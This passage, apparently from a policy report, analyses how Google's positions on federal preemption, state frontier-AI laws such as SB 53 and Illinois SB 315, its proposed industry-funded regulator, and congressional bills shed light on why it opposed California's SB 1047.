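| Google disliked SB 1047's design | Decide on the details | Accept | Little reason to support |

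Google's response to a binding federal bill would be the most informative test of whether it really prefers federal regulation, especially if the bill left state laws in place. If the bill overrode stricter state laws, Google might support it to reduce its overall obligations, which would be hard to distinguish from such a preference.

The moratorium is a less certain test. A company that mainly feared fifty different sets of rules might accept a period with no rules, even if it hoped Congress would eventually write a single set. Google's proposals to Congress for replacing the state laws would then matter more than whether it supported the moratorium.

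If Google accepted a light state law only when it was about to pass, the company may just have recognized that it had lost. Support while legislators were still choosing between a light law and a strict one would also be ambiguous, since Google could have been trying to avoid the strict one. The clearest evidence that Google objected to the bill's design would be that it proposed specific amendments and then supported the bill once legislators had adopted them.

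## What has Google supported and opposed since 2024?

In March 2025, less than six months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Google asked the Trump administration to support overriding state laws on frontier models. Since then, lawmakers have considered a moratorium on state AI laws with no federal rule to replace them, state laws lighter than SB 1047, and binding federal bills. Google's responses to these proposals help show whether it opposed SB 1047 because it prefers federal regulation, opposes binding duties, or disliked the bill's design.

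### Overriding state laws

Google asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier AI in its comments on the AI Action Plan, the White House's statement of its AI policy. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) called preemption "properly a federal prerogative" that would ensure "a unified national framework." Google repeated the request in a blog post, warning of "a chaotic patchwork" of state rules.

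Google named hardly any binding federal duties for frontier developers that could replace state ones under a national framework. It wanted NIST to create voluntary evaluations, write security guidelines and develop safety benchmarks. It opposed disclosure rules that would expose trade secrets or help adversaries get around a model's safeguards. It argued that developers should not bear responsibility when customers misuse their models, whereas SB 1047 would have required developers to plan for misuse. Google did accept that governments might impose legal obligations on high-risk uses of AI, and wanted those obligations to fall on whoever controlled each step.

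Congress soon considered a much broader measure, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that Republicans had put in a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on July 1, 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In its March comments, Google addressed state laws that affected frontier models and envisaged some kind of national framework, however thin, so the comments are not an endorsement of the moratorium.

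Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the laws stayed in force unless a court struck them down. The consultancy FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the department joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination.

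It is unclear whether Google supported the order. The company mentioned neither the order nor the moratorium in its main 2026 AI policy paper. The trade association CCIA has campaigned openly for preemption, which it estimated would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast noted that this figure rests on CCIA's assumptions about how quickly businesses would adopt AI.

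### Lighter state laws

California legislators returned to frontier AI with SB 53, another bill by Wiener. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047 (Office of Governor Newsom, 2025). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called it "a very light-touch approach" in its legislative analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

SB 53 keeps SB 1047's computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations but puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarize their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

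The law largely lets the company decide what its framework contains. It does not require developers to withhold a dangerous model. Legislators dropped a plan for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, a negligible sum for Google.

The committee's summary of positions did not mention Google. It listed Anthropic as a supporter and the trade association Chamber of Progress as an opponent. CCIA, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless it was amended, although the committee cautioned that some groups might not have updated their positions after late changes. Meta called the law "a positive step" after Newsom signed it, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

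New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, ended up close to California's. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) described the differences as minor but meaningful. According to *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, an audit requirement was dropped from the New York bill after months of negotiation and heavy industry influence. That account doesn't establish what Google asked for.

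Illinois kept an audit requirement in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 7, 2026. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027. From 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor each year, which neither California nor New York requires. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

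Before the Illinois bill passed, Moore (2026) reported in *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. Google did not respond to a request for comment. The Chamber of Progress, which lists Google as a partner, lobbied against the bill, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*. The Chamber, CCIA and another association, NetChoice, objected that the audit requirement was premature because certified auditors, auditing methods and agreed safety standards did not yet exist, according to a summary by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

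Google took a different view of audits in June 2026, a month before Pritzker signed the law. Its *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed annual independent audits to check whether developers followed their own safety frameworks, which is essentially what Illinois requires. Google thought established audit firms could do this before technical standards were ready. It was proposing a federal system and did not endorse the Illinois bill, but the paper is a good reason not to treat the Chamber of Progress's objections as Google's own.

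In the same paper, Google wrote that it had "supported U.S. state legislation requiring frontier AI frameworks," along with transparency and incident reporting. All three state laws fit that description, but Google did not name any of them or say when it gave its support. Without the timing, it is hard to tell whether Google objected mainly to SB 1047's design or was accepting laws that were going to pass anyway.

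The three laws also weaken the argument that state regulation creates a patchwork, at least for frontier models. Illinois closely followed California's and New York's definitions, thresholds and structure, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). OpenAI told Moore that the states were helping to create "a de facto nationwide approach." They have done so partly by requiring what large developers already do. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. Google DeepMind already had its Frontier Safety Framework, so having to publish and follow such a document would not have been much of a burden.

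### State laws on chatbots

Google has been involved in a different kind of state law, covering consumer chatbots and their users, especially children. In the NPR report *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, McQue (2026) described the company as helping to draft such laws while pushing for loopholes. According to McQue, technology companies wanted wording that would exempt some of their key products.

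Google has asked for binding federal rules on the same subject. It wants platforms to be required to remind users that a chatbot is not a person, filter out sexual or romantic content, and avoid encouraging emotional dependency. It also wants a ban on gamified rewards that keep children using a product, and a requirement that chatbots direct people to help when they raise suicide or self-harm. Google therefore does not oppose every binding duty on AI companies, though a company can accept rules about what its chatbot tells a teenager and still resist a law that might stop it from releasing a model.

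### Google's plan for a federal regulator

The June 2026 paper also contained a plan for regulating frontier developers, which Google had not offered in 2024. It suggested that federal policymakers consider a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO), a private body funded by the industry and overseen by a federal agency such as the Commerce Department. Google compared it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, and noted that such bodies "write and enforce binding rules on their members."

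Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. Before releasing a materially new model, it would attest to the FARO that it had followed its published framework and applied appropriate standards for testing and reducing risk. Auditors would at first check only whether the company had followed its procedures. Once the FARO adopted technical standards, it could require auditors to assess the models themselves.

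| | SB 1047 (final text) | Google's 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | California's Attorney General | An industry-funded body under a federal agency |
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs | 10²⁶ operations at first, then a standard based on capabilities |
| Before release | Test the model and withhold it if the risk is unreasonable | Attest to following the company's framework and appropriate testing standards |
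| Audit reports | Public, with redactions | Confidential, after the company has had a chance to respond |
| Penalties | Fines, damages and injunctions | Not specified |

This was a substantial change from March 2025, when Google wanted NIST's evaluations of frontier models to be voluntary. Google also narrowed Walker's 2024 principle that rules should address "outputs, not inputs." It still applied the principle to everyday AI products, but accepted rules about how companies secure, test and prepare to release frontier models.

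The plan has obvious gaps. Industry representatives would sit on the FARO's board, but Google did not say how many seats they would hold. A company with a weak framework could easily pass a procedural audit, because the auditor would measure it against its own promises. Google wanted the FARO to verify safety practices before a release, but did not say whether the FARO could block it. A critic argued in Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* that Google was helping to "define what counts as an AI problem" as well as recommending rules.

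Google was also less direct about preemption than it had been in 2025. It wrote that the federal government "should ultimately be the lead jurisdiction" on issues important to national security, but did not explicitly ask Congress to override state laws. A lead jurisdiction could regulate alongside the states or in place of them, so Google may have changed its position or only its tone.

### Binding bills in Congress

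Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a binding federal bill a month later. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that it proposed audits and transparency reports and grew out of a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. The bill also covers incident reporting. These subjects overlap heavily with Google's proposals, although Google wrote its paper before the bill existed and did not endorse it there.

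As introduced, the bill would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in those areas. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised version with floor preemption, under which a federal minimum overrides weaker state laws but leaves more protective ones in place. States could then, for example, go further than Congress on audits. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast noted that the full revised text was not yet public. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

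It is unclear whether Google backs either version of the bill. Support for the revised version would be stronger evidence that Google prefers federal regulation than support for the original, because the revised version would leave stricter state laws in place. CCIA was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted praising the bill in July, but this is weak evidence of CCIA's position and weaker evidence of Google's.

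Senators have discussed a stricter approach. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarized a Reuters report on a draft bill that would require developers to design their products to try to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the US companies with models advanced enough for the draft to cover them.

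The negotiators were John Thune, the Senate majority leader, Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz. Cruz took part even though he had led the opposition to the voluntary Future of AI Innovation Act two years earlier. By mid-September the senators had not published a text. They were still discussing how much power the government should have, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

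The Senate draft would test Google's preference for federal regulation more severely than the FRONTIER Act would, because it combines the preemption Google requested in 2025 with a power Google did not propose in 2026, to block models. Google's position on the draft is unclear. Binding rules have met resistance in the Senate. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills in September.

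### The institute after 2024

Google continued to support federal testing of AI models after Trump returned to office. In its March 2025 comments, when AISI's future was in doubt, Google said it was "particularly valuable" for the government to be able to evaluate frontier models in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons. It also encouraged NIST to continue its work on frontier security. The institute became CAISI that year, and Axios attributed the new name to the administration's move away from safety and toward rapid growth.

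Senators reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in February 2026. Their announcement, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill*, included endorsements from trade associations and nonprofit groups. One of them, SIIA, pointed out that Britain's equivalent institute had ten times CAISI's staff and funding. The announcement did not quote Google or any other leading AI developer, so Google's absence is weak evidence that it had lost interest.

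The Act is also missing from a list of more than 20 federal bills that Google endorsed in 2026. Wall's *Google Supports Bipartisan Bills to Prepare U.S. Workforce for AI Transition* limits that list to bills on jobs, training and AI adoption, so Google had no particular reason to include the Act. Cantwell or Young sponsored several of the listed bills. Google may well still support the Act, but it did not renew its endorsement in either document.

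Google's agreement to open its models to testing is firmer evidence. FGS Global reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed on May 5, 2026 to give the federal government access to new models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements with AISI on access to their models about 20 months earlier, in August 2024, while Google was campaigning for the institute's authorization.

Political pressure had also grown by then. Anthropic had just released Claude Mythos to a limited group, raising fears about the misuse of powerful models, and the administration was considering an order on government oversight of new models. In early June, Trump signed an order asking developers to submit frontier models for a voluntary 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That month, Google backed giving the government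 early access to models that advance the state of the art in sensitive national security areas. It wanted the FARO to complement these arrangements rather than replace them.

### The White House accord

Google also signed the White House accord of September 29, 2026. Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, joined the leaders of Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI in committing their companies to internal risk controls, outside auditors and independent scrutiny by their boards. IANS's *Pichai backs White House AI safety accord* (2026) reported that the accord created neither legally enforceable standards nor a government regulator. Trump called it "morally binding" and "all self-regulating." He was considering a committee of about ten people to monitor the industry, but did not say what authority it would have.

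Pichai compared the new processes to large corporations' financial controls and said the president had asked the industry "to step up." Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms less generously as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Google had already accepted independent audits in June, so the accord required little more of it on that point. The accord left out the federally supervised regulator that Google had proposed, but signing it didn't require Google to abandon that plan, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described the accord as "a start."

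Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had taken a stronger position earlier that month. He endorsed an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to improve AI models more slowly. Amodei also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators embedded access to its systems, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Hassabis announced no similar commitment, according to Lau and colleagues, so his endorsement is better evidence of his own views than of Google's policy. Four AI chatbot subscribers nevertheless included Google in a proposed class action alleging that the companies broke antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown.
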